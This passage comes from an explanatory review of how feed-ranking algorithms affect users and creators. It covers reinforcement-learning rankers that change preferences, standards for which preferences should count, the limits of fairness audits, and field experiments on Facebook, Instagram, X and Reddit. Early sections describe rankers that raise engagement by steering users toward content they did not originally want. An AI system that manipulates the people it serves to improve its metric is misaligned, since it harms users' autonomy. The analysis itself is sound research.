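| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Plain RL got the most engagement, but by showing people things they would not originally have wanted to see. The penalty largely fixed this. It reduced engagement by about 30 percent compared with plain RL, but by only about 8 percent compared with the short-sighted ranker. The paper calls the loss slight, but few companies would accept a 30 percent drop.

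The sum also favors the penalized rankers, because they trained on it. When the researchers replaced the true preferences with their network's estimates, plain RL scored 8.91 instead of 6.33, so the estimates understated the damage, though they still put the rankers in the right order. A random feed isn't neutral either, since even balanced content moves some users' opinions in Rossi and colleagues' model.

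### Short horizons and real feeds

A company might reduce this effect by using short-sighted rankers instead of ones that plan ahead. In the table, the short-sighted ranker moved people less than plain RL did, but it still moved them, as do the rankers of Rossi and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues. A short-sighted ranker doesn't choose an item because of its later effect on the user, but the item still has that effect.

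Short horizons also create problems that longer ones solve. Clickbait wins the next click but erodes trust in the feed, so a ranker optimized only for the next click will always promote it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, but they conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

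Sources disagree about how widely feeds use reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe its "growing ubiquity" in social media, but the two Facebook papers they cite cover a general software platform and a system for deciding how often to deliver something to users. Neither shows that reinforcement learning ranks Facebook's main feed. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues cited work led by YouTube and Meta that had brought significant gains in practice, but De Pasquale and colleagues still called long-term optimization largely experimental in 2026. X's published ranker scores one request at a time.

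These accounts are compatible if companies use reinforcement learning in some parts of their systems and not others. Public evidence doesn't show that reinforcement learning controls most of what people see in 2026, so the argument from long-horizon planning is better read as a warning about that design than as an explanation of today's feeds. Companies can also optimize for longer-term behavior without reinforcement learning. Meta, for example, has experimented with ranking posts by whether people say they would return for more like them.

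### Selection without foresight

Rankers that never plan ahead can still come to behave as if they did, if something selects among them. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move, for the following rewards:

| | Cooperated last round | Defected last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | ½ | −½ |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round. But a program that keeps defecting gets −½ per round, while one that keeps cooperating gets 0. Cooperation stands for any choice that gives up reward now for more later, such as showing a left-wing user articles they won't click.

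Programs that learned only from the current reward almost always defected, as the researchers intended. The researchers then trained many programs side by side, periodically replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each program still learned only from its current reward. Programs that had already been cooperating scored better when they were compared, so the selection step copied them.

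The same selection had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender, where showing a topic raised users' interest in it and users left if they disliked what they saw. Selection made predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, those that had gone through selection changed users' interests more than equally accurate ones that hadn't, while at lower accuracy they changed them less.

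A company that runs several versions of its ranker for two weeks and keeps the winner does something comparable. Each version may predict only the next reaction, but the test measures everything users do over the two weeks, including what they do because that version has changed them. The effective horizon is therefore the length of the test. This is an analogy, and companies try far fewer variants than an evolutionary algorithm does, but small biases can accumulate. Suppose hostile posts attract replies, and each of 100 launches in a year raises their share of the feed by 0.2 percent. A single test would probably not detect the change, but by the end of the year their share would be 22 percent higher.

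Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which rotates programs through different copies of the environment so that the later gain from one program's short-term loss goes to another program. It reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in the game but did not work well in the news simulation. A company could imitate it by moving users between versions every day. But this would also hide slow benefits, such as the recovery in viewing time that YouTube saw three months after it demoted trashy videos.

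### Which preferences should count?

Penalizing changed preferences assumes that the earlier ones deserve protection. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues examines that assumption with an invented user, Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0, Bob initially rates being shown conspiracy content at −100, but he rates it at 100 once the content has changed him.

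Suppose the recommender uses Bob's rating at each moment, as engagement-based reinforcement learning in effect does. Showing him conspiracies over three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the objective favors changing him. Using only his final view is worse, because the objective then favors converting him even over a single step.

If the system instead relies on Bob's initial preferences, and he is already a conspiracy theorist when it first learns about him, it will work to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Relying on initial preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that relied on his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

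Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find a flaw in each.

| What the system maximizes | Where it goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction at each moment | It converts Bob |
| Satisfaction as judged at the end | It converts Bob even sooner |
| Satisfaction by initial preferences | It locks in a Bob who already believes, and traps Derek |
| Satisfaction by the preferences people would have had without the system | It still pushes Derek, who would have kept his ambition |
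| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how preferences would have developed | It often can do nothing, and can't help people change for the better |
| Satisfaction with the next item only | It chooses clickbait |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change people, as with Derek |
| Only improvements over doing nothing that every possible version of the person would accept | With Bob, only doing nothing qualifies |

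Most people would probably favor Bob's original preferences because the recommender manipulated him. If the content were Spanish lessons, which Bob hated at first and later valued, his ratings could be exactly the same, −100 and then 100, but many people would favor his later preferences. A formula that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases alike. To separate them, it would also have to account for how Bob changed his mind, for example whether he had good information and could have stopped.

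Two of the standards also require knowing how people would have developed without the system. For a feed, "without the system" could mean a random feed, a list of the latest posts from followed accounts, or no app at all, and each would leave people with somewhat different preferences.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive answer exists, but they point out that people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. The strictest standard in the table may be more useful as a veto than as a goal. If users objected to a type of post when they joined and still object after a year of seeing it, a platform can demote it without deciding whether to trust their earlier or later preferences. Gabriel's case is harder. He came to want videos about diagnosing himself with ADHD after watching dozens of them, so his earlier and later preferences conflict, and more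 data on what he watches would reflect only the later ones.

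## Harms that accuracy and fairness audits miss

A component-level audit tests the model alone and leaves out how users respond later. Rismani and colleagues give examples for AI systems in general, such as searching training data for harmful content and comparing a model's outputs across protected groups. An auditor of a ranker might ask:

- Do posts that the model gives a 4 percent chance of a reply get replies about 4 percent of the time?
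- Of the posts that people would like, does the ranker show the same share to men as to women?
- Do creators from different groups get similar exposure this week?

Accuracy and fairness audits take the current users and posts as given, and better predictions would not remove this limit. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even a perfectly accurate ranker can spread attention very unevenly, because people mostly look at the top of a list and a tiny difference in score can decide who appears there.

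### Users who leave

De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform with 1,000 users, 495 in group 1 and 505 in group 2. Group 2 is slightly more interested in the content, so each of its members has a 50 percent chance of getting a recommendation, compared with 40 percent in group 1. Anyone who gets no recommendation leaves, and a newcomer takes their place. The chance that a newcomer belongs to group 1 equals that group's current share of users, because people tend to join platforms where they find others like themselves.

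In the first round, an average of 297 people leave group 1 and 252.5 leave group 2. Group 1 supplies 49.5 percent of the 549.5 newcomers, or 272 people, so it ends the round with 198 + 272 = 470 members. In general, if s is group 1's share,

s(t+1) = s(t) − 0.1·s(t)·(1 − s(t))

where 0.1 is the gap between the two recommendation rates. The average results are:

| Round | Group 1 | Group 2 | Users who get a recommendation |
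| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 495 | 505 | 45% |
| 1 | 470 | 530 | 45% |
| 2 | 445 | 555 | 46% |
| 3 | 420 | 580 | 46% |
| 10 | 263 | 737 | 47% |
| 20 | 112 | 888 | 49% |
| 30 | 43 | 957 | 50% |

Suppose the ranker is perfect and recommends content to exactly those who want it. Its error rate is then zero for both groups in every round. An auditor who compared recommendation rates would see 40 percent for one group and 50 percent for the other, but might accept the gap because it just meets the four-fifths rule. Under this rule of thumb, which US regulators use for hiring, a group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. The audit would give the same result in round 30 as at the start. Meanwhile, the platform's overall figures would improve, because the remaining users are easier to please.

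If the recommendation rates stay fixed, group 1 eventually disappears. De Pasquale and colleagues instead describe a small group that persists, as in the simulation they adapted from *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023). In that simulation, the less interested group fell from 504 users to 89 and remained at that size. Each simulated user had a lasting level of interest, so those with enough interest kept getting recommendations and stayed.

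The groups in that simulation also differed far more, with average interest of 0.7 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the same 40 and 50 percent of people always got recommendations, group 1 would settle at about 43 percent of users. The severe decline in the table therefore depends on everyone facing a new risk of leaving in each round.

The result also depends on who joins. If half of the newcomers always came from each group, group 1 would settle at about 45 percent. Newcomers probably resemble existing users more on a social network, where people follow their friends, than in an online shop. The decline is also unrealistically fast, since more than half of the users leave in each round. If only 1 percent of those without a recommendation left each round, the decline would take about 100 times as many rounds.

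Whether the decline is a harm depends on what people lose by leaving. Someone who quits a chess site because they dislike chess loses very little. But if residents use the platform to argue about closing streets to cars, those who leave lose a say, and those who stay may mistake the remaining opinions for those of the whole town.

### How an early lead grows

A ranker can also drive away creators. Suppose two new creators each make a video that 10 percent of viewers would like. The platform shows each video to 20 people, and by chance the first gets three likes and the second gets one. If the ranker then always shows the video with the higher like rate, the next 10,000 viewers all see the first. Its rate falls from 15 percent toward 10 percent but stays above the second video's 5 percent, so the ranker never shows the second video again.

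Luck alone would put one of the two creators ahead after 20 viewers about 79 percent of the time, though not always by this much. An accuracy test would barely detect the mistake, because the forecast for the winner becomes almost exact and the wrong forecast for the loser applies to only 20 of the 10,040 views.

De Pasquale and colleagues call this a rich-get-richer effect and note that it gives people a reason to buy fake early engagement from click farms. The effect may also change how much work newcomers do. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models a creator who must decide how much to invest in quality before the platform knows anything about them. If good work hardly improves a newcomer's chance of exposure, they have little reason to do it. The paper considers a "discovery bounty", a payment that depends on results.

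### What creators learn to make

A ranker can match content to viewers' interests perfectly and still make the content worse. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a ranker that shows viewers everything in their preferred category, regardless of quality. Creators then have no reason to make an effort, so quality collapses. If the ranker instead shows only content that meets a minimum quality, creators have a reason to improve their work. Some viewers then get content that isn't worth their time, but their attention encourages creators to make better content that other viewers value more.

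The reward for quality also depends on how steeply exposure falls from one rank to the next. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) considers one rule that always shows the best item and another that picks at random from all but the worst. With ten creators, the random rule gives each of the top nine an 11 percent chance of exposure, so a creator only has to beat one rival to get that chance.

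Creators may also focus on passing the platform's test. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes platforms that first try each video on a small audience, whose reactions depend largely on the cover and the first three seconds. In its toy model, new content grows threefold, and all the added videos are mass-produced to just pass the trial. Good content then makes up about 7 percent of the top recommendation pool. This shows how vulnerable such a trial could be, but the figure assumes that every added video passes.

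*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, applies this idea to public debate. Clementson argues that people learn from rankers which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to read. He begins with two experiments that seem to conflict. Changing Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election did not measurably change several political attitudes over three months, while a later experiment on X found that the platform's ranked feed shifted some opinions.

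Both experiments measured how a feed affects its readers. They would probably miss most of the effect that concerns Clementson, because participants with an altered feed still read posts by people who were writing for the platform's usual ranker. His argument is therefore compatible with either result, but neither is evidence for it.

Some evidence suggests that creators try to adapt to ranking. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which some creators believed that ranking favors provocative posts and adjusted their work accordingly. Some even thought that toxic comments might help. Such beliefs can change what people publish even if they are wrong. The Polish party's estimate that its posts became more negative after Facebook's 2018 change is more direct evidence, although it had no comparison group.

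The political scientist Kevin Munger argues on his blog that audience feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media, and he is skeptical of companies' claims about the power of their algorithms. People who crave likes would adapt to their audience even in a chronological feed. But a ranker influences the size and makeup of that audience, so it is hard to separate the effects of ranking and audience feedback without randomly changing how some creators' posts are ranked and studying what those creators then write.

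### Guaranteeing creators some exposure

One remedy is to guarantee each group of creators a minimum amount of exposure. De Pasquale and colleagues write this as an optimization problem:

maximize Σᵤ Σₖ v(k)·r(u, k), with E(j) ≥ ε for every group j

Here v(k) is the chance that a user looks at position k, and r(u, k) is the relevance to user u of the item in that position. E(j) is the average exposure of group j, found by adding up v(k) over the positions its items occupy, and ε is the guaranteed minimum.

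A feed of 35 posts has about 10⁴⁰ possible orders, too many to check. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore let the ranker assign each item a share of each position, which turns the task into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The ranker then draws orders at random so that each item occupies each position in proportion to its assigned share. The guarantee holds on average across these draws, but not necessarily in each feed.

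An example with three creators and three groups of users illustrates the remedy. Each user sees one item, and the table gives the relevance of each creator's work.

| User group | Number of users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the system recommends the most relevant creator to each group, groups A and B get Creator 1 and group C gets Creator 2. Creator 2 then receives only 10 of 210 recommendations, or 4.8 percent, and Creator 3 receives none. Creators in this example are likely to quit if they get less than 10 percent, so both leave, and the relevance of the best item available to group C falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Because group C is small, total relevance falls by less than 4 percent, and a company that checked only the average might not notice.

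De Pasquale and colleagues consider an alternative, a minimum based on opportunity, which guarantees each creator exposure in proportion to the total relevance of their work. Creator 2's total is 59 and Creator 3's is 1, so the rule protects Creator 2 without promoting much irrelevant work. The table compares the two rules when each is strict enough to give Creator 2 a safe 15 percent.

| Situation | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total relevance |
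| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule, all creators present | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 189 |
| No rule, after Creators 2 and 3 leave | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 182 |
| Minimum exposure | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 150 |
| Minimum opportunity | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 178 |

In this example, total relevance is slightly higher if the platform lets Creator 2 leave, although De Pasquale and colleagues argue more generally that fairness can improve a system's overall performance over time. Keeping Creator 2 adds 7 points of relevance for group C, but it requires showing Creator 2's work to about 21 members of group B, who together lose 10.75 points. A platform might still reasonably keep Creator 2, because group C is small and would otherwise have almost nothing to read. De Pasquale and colleagues note that Creator 3 could also deserve protection if they were the only one to express some viewpoint.

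### Fairness each day or over a week

A platform can lose less relevance under such a rule by applying it over a longer period. Suppose local news must get 30 percent of a site's recommendations. Readers rate the relevance of local stories at 0.7 on Monday and 0.3 on Tuesday, and that of other stories at 0.6 and 0.8. If the rule applies to the two days combined, the site can recommend more local stories on Monday and fewer on Tuesday.

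If the rule applies every day, the site does best by showing only local stories on Monday and 30 percent local stories on Tuesday, for an average relevance of 0.675. If the rule applies to the two days together, Monday's local stories already satisfy it, so the site can show none on Tuesday and raise average relevance to 0.75. An auditor who looked only at Tuesday's feed would fail the site, even though local news got half of all recommendations over the two days.

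De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple controller that compares each group's exposure so far with what it should have had by that point, and raises the group's scores in proportion to any shortfall. If local news should have had 30,000 views by Wednesday night but has had 24,000, and the controller adds 0.01 for each thousand missing views, every local story's score rises by 0.06. The site then sorts stories by score as usual, so the method is fast enough for a live feed.

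This controller has a target, as a thermostat does, whereas a typical ranker does not. Someone still has to choose the target, and a bad choice can hurt the people the controller is supposed to help.

### When equal treatment backfires

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses bank loans to show how a model can pass a fairness audit and still cause harm. It compares a bank that only maximizes profit with one that must lend to two groups at equal rates and one that must approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

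In a lending simulation, repaying a loan raised a borrower's credit score by 75 points, and defaulting lowered it by 150. A loan therefore raised a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment was above two-thirds. The bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, so it expected to profit only if the chance was above 80 percent. When the bank's threshold is higher than the borrower's, as it was here, a bank that maximizes profit can't lower a group's average score.

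Liu and colleagues applied the three policies to a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003. Requiring equal lending rates led the bank to make so many risky loans to Black borrowers that their average score fell. Requiring equal approval rates among applicants who would repay gave Black borrowers about the same result as maximizing profit. When a default cost the bank ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, neither requirement lowered their average score.

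Fairness rules help in more cases if the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay. The model covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no effect on a person's score, so it is of little use for predicting effects over many years. But it does show that a rule that equalizes treatment today can fail to help the disadvantaged group later.

The reassuring result about profit probably doesn't apply to a feed. A bank loses money when a borrower defaults, but a platform can gain from a video that harms its viewer, as in Gabriel's case. Liu and colleagues describe a different problem in advertising. An agency that advertises only to the most interested people may leave behind groups with lower average interest. This may have happened when computer companies aimed their advertising at men in the 1980s.

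### Can fairness pay for itself?

De Pasquale and colleagues credit the 2018 paper with the insight that long-term objectives can change the trade-off between fairness and utility. But that paper did not show that fairness raises profit. It proposes an alternative in which the bank maximizes the disadvantaged group's scores within a limit on lost profit, which still costs the bank money.

*Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) models a platform where the number of creators grows when they get more exposure, a larger pool of creators offers better content, and better content attracts more viewers. A ranker that always picks the best content available now can therefore prevent better content from developing.

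Suppose celebrity clips are always worth 0.6 to viewers, while local reporting is worth 0.5 now but would reach 0.9 if more people produced it. A ranker that picks the best current option will show the clips forever. One that shows local reporting instead loses 0.1 per view for a while but can later gain 0.3 per view.

Kiyohara and colleagues prove that the short-sighted ranker is nearly optimal if all responses are linear and every group of creators improves at the same rate. It can fall short of that if some groups would improve more than others, or if improvement levels off as a group grows. In their first simulation, which had both of these conditions, the short-sighted ranker lost creators and produced less total value for viewers than one that looked ahead. Equal exposure kept the most creators but produced less value than the ranker that looked ahead.

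The results were less favorable in a simulation based on viewing records for 1,411 people and 3,326 videos. The short-sighted ranker beat equal exposure and did about as well as the look-ahead ranker, while a mixture of the two rankers did best. The simulation took viewers' tastes from real data, but not the rules for how many creators and viewers join or leave. Kiyohara and colleagues also cite earlier work in which, with a fixed number of creators, more random exposure could discourage high-quality niche content. So the benefits of fairness can make up for its losses, but a platform would have to measure how its creators respond to exposure before relying on this.

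### Sound parts in an unsafe system

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues, as Leveson does in safety engineering, that safety depends on how people, software and organizations interact. AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of predictive performance, is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The paper treats good performance and good results on fairness tests as necessary but not enough to establish that a system is safe.

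One of its examples is the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker. But the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed. A platform would make a similar mistake if it took a ranker's good record in an online shop as proof that the ranker was safe for political news.

Another example is a model that allocated extra health care using patients' past costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. This shows the danger of a bad proxy, but it is weaker evidence that audits miss harms, because an auditor could find the fault by comparing the model's scores with patients' actual illnesses, without studying any feedback loop.

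### What audits do well

Audits have a practical advantage over a hazard analysis because they produce numbers that a company can use to stop a launch. The company can decide in advance that error rates may differ by at most two percentage points between groups, and an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test. Zanon Brenck's hazard analysis of Instagram gives no threshold at which any of the unsafe control actions it identifies becomes unacceptable.

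An audit can also catch defects that a control diagram would not show. Suppose a ranker processes Portuguese poorly and predicts that 2 percent of viewers will like a typical Portuguese post, when 5 percent would. The diagram's arrow from the ranker to its users would look the same with or without this error, but an auditor who compared predictions with reactions in each language would find it quickly. Rismani and colleagues, who want analysts to look beyond components, still call such checks "an essential first step."

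A feedback loop can also reduce a bias. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, the recommender at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As more clicks arrived, the error shrank to about zero. An audit on the first day would have found a real bias, but only later tests could show that the loop was removing it. The error shrank because new clicks measured interest accurately, which wouldn't be true for a group that rarely saw the content.

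Some fairness researchers already go beyond tests at a single moment. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) surveys methods that estimate the later effects of a decision or update a model as the population changes. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) combine the two approaches in an algorithm that lets engineers set a limit, such as 5 percent, on the chance that it returns a model with unfair long-term effects. The method applies to classifiers, which sort cases into categories. To adapt it to a feed, engineers would need to measure what happens to people later, such as whether they leave or become less well informed, and they can't get that measure from the engagement logs of people who have left.

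## What experiments on real feeds have measured

Engagement logs show how users react to a ranker, but not whether it has changed what they think. To find out, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds for weeks or months and then give everyone the same survey. Four trials on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on political attitudes. Three later trials, all run at least partly on X, found small effects.

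Most of these trials measured affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own political party than toward the other. Surveys often measure such feelings with a "thermometer" that runs from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics and Meta staff jointly ran the 2020 trials on users who had agreed to take part. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

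*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users given a chronological feed, newest posts first, with users left on the default ranking. The trial ran from September 24 to December 23 and covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school at the lead author's university. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. For about half of them, the experiment demoted all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics.

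A third trial removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months. A fourth showed users less content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, 2026). The figures below for the chronological and no-reshares feeds come from the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

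| Change to the feed | What users then saw | Effect on political attitudes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest posts first | On Facebook, 15% more political content, 69% more from untrustworthy sources, 43% less uncivil content | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Less than half as much political news, 31% less from untrustworthy sources | None detected, though news knowledge fell |
| Fewer like-minded posts | 36% of views from like-minded sources instead of 54% | None detected |
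| Fewer posts from untrustworthy sources | About 70% less from such sources | None detected |

Switching to a chronological feed cut the time people spent on the platforms by about a fifth. Participants with the default ranking spent 73 percent more time there each day than the average monthly US user, while those with chronological feeds spent 37 percent more.

Nyhan and colleagues' sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects on attitudes. Seven of their eight main estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (SD) of zero, and they could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight measures. An effect of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. None of their 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with strong political views, was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

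With the weights used in the neutral user's example, Rossi and colleagues' opinion model would have predicted a bigger change. Suppose each like-minded post has a position of 1, each post from the other side −1, and every other post 0. The average position was then 0.33 in the control group (53.7 percent like-minded minus 20.7 percent from the other side) and 0.08 in the treatment group (36.2 minus 27.9). With α = γ, the model predicts that users' long-run opinions would move toward neutral by half the difference, or about 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. If opinions had a standard deviation of 0.6 on that scale, the shift would be 0.2 SD, which the trial would have detected.

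Posts must therefore have much less influence than in that example, or opinions must take much longer than three months to settle. The first explanation is plausible because political content made up only 6.9 percent of what the median US user saw on Facebook.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

The control group's ranker changed during the chronological trial. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the trial to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24 percent during a period that overlapped with the trial.

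This weakens the finding that Facebook's ranker showed users less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have. Of the trial's 91 days, 51 fell on or after election day. If the emergency measures cut untrustworthy content in ranked feeds by 24 percent on those days and did not affect chronological feeds, switching from Facebook's ordinary ranking to a chronological feed would have increased such content by about 46 percent, not the reported 69 percent. This correction is crude, partly because the two papers define untrustworthy content differently, but it suggests that the emergency measures account for about a third of the reported increase.

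In Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and agreed that readers should not apply the results to other periods. They said their overall conclusions stood and their paper had acknowledged the possible effect of changes to the algorithm. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced its changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

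The reply is convincing about attitudes. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 percent without any measurable effect on attitudes, so a temporary 24 percent cut in the control group probably didn't hide an effect. The reply is less convincing about exposure, because the original paper's abstract refers only to Facebook's "default algorithms" and doesn't indicate that the default had changed.

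### Moving hostile posts up or down

The 2020 trials changed the order or sources of posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that instead targeted posts expressing hostility toward political opponents or contempt for democratic rules. The researchers recruited 1,256 X users in July and August 2024 and reranked their feeds with a browser extension, without help from X. *Science* published the paper in 2025 under a different title.

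A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Hostile posts made up about 11 percent of what participants saw during the first three days, when the extension changed nothing. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts down in some feeds and added more of them in others. Each treatment had its own control group.

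| Outcome compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the trial (degrees) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

This is good evidence that a ranker can change how people feel about their opponents, because the effects went in opposite directions, as expected, and most participants noticed no change in their feeds. Northeastern Global News also reports that the effects in the published version were about two degrees each way.

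The effect sizes are much less certain. The 95 percent confidence intervals for warmth ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees in one experiment and from −4.79 to −0.17 degrees in the other. Adding a few hostile posts apparently had as much effect as removing nearly all of them, which could be a real asymmetry or noise.

Piccardi and colleagues equate the shifts to at least three years of rising polarization in the US. This comparison makes the shifts sound longer-lasting than the evidence supports, because the final survey took place the day after the trial ended. The differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by then.

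The result is compatible with those from 2020. Nyhan and colleagues' treatment reduced uncivil content only from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of views. The chronological feed reduced it much more but also showed people more political and untrustworthy content, so its effects may have partly canceled each other out. The findings of all these trials could be correct if hostile posts polarize people but like-minded posts in general don't.

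### Switching X's ranker on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranker instead of a modified one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed for about seven weeks. Because 76 percent of participants had been using the ranked feed before the trial and 24 percent the chronological one, the researchers could measure the effects of switching the ranker on and of switching it off.

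| Effect (SD) | Switching on | Switching off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No significant change |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | No significant change |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | No significant change |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | No significant change |
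| Partisanship and affective polarization | No significant change | No significant change |

One of the largest differences was in opinions of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. People who switched to the ranked feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view him positively. The attitude effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

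X's ranker showed people more posts from conservatives and political activists and 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people who switched the ranker on began following conservative activists and would have kept seeing their posts even after switching it off. Users usually keep following an account once they have followed it.

This possibility matters for a closed loop because a ranker's past actions could keep affecting users after it stops acting, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Among the roughly 550 people who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, about 12 percent of one group and 8 percent of the other followed any conservative account, a difference of around ten people.

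The asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance. The observed effects differ from perfectly symmetrical ones by almost three standard errors, according to a rough calculation from the reported results. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from other users in ways that made them more responsive to the ranker. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but acknowledge they could not rule out differences in personality.

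If the explanation is right, it could account for the null result of the chronological feed trial on Facebook and Instagram, because participants had already spent years with ranked feeds and kept following the same accounts. It explains Nyhan and colleagues' result less well, because their treatment demoted like-minded posts even from accounts people already followed.

### Five alternative rankers for six months

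Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer trial. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The 9,386 participants had either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

- One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
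- Another did the same but also demoted insults and outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views.

Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Two rankers individually reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount, the one that also demoted insults (−0.042 SD) and the one that added news (−0.044 SD). Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side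 or support for partisan violence.

The polarization result is plausible but uncertain. It was one of ten main outcomes, and with ten independent tests there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass the usual significance threshold by luck. But the estimates for all five rankers pointed in the same direction, and the effect was similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

The cause of the effect is also unclear. Every alternative partly overrode the platforms' own ranking, so people may have benefited just from seeing fewer of the posts it normally put first, rather than from seeing constructive posts. A sixth group with randomly reordered feeds would have helped to separate these explanations.

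The alternatives had little effect on how long people used the platforms. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's own ranker was apparently not maximizing the time people spent there. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially with the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes. A platform that adopted one of these might reduce polarization a little but annoy some of its users.

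### Measuring a platform's power

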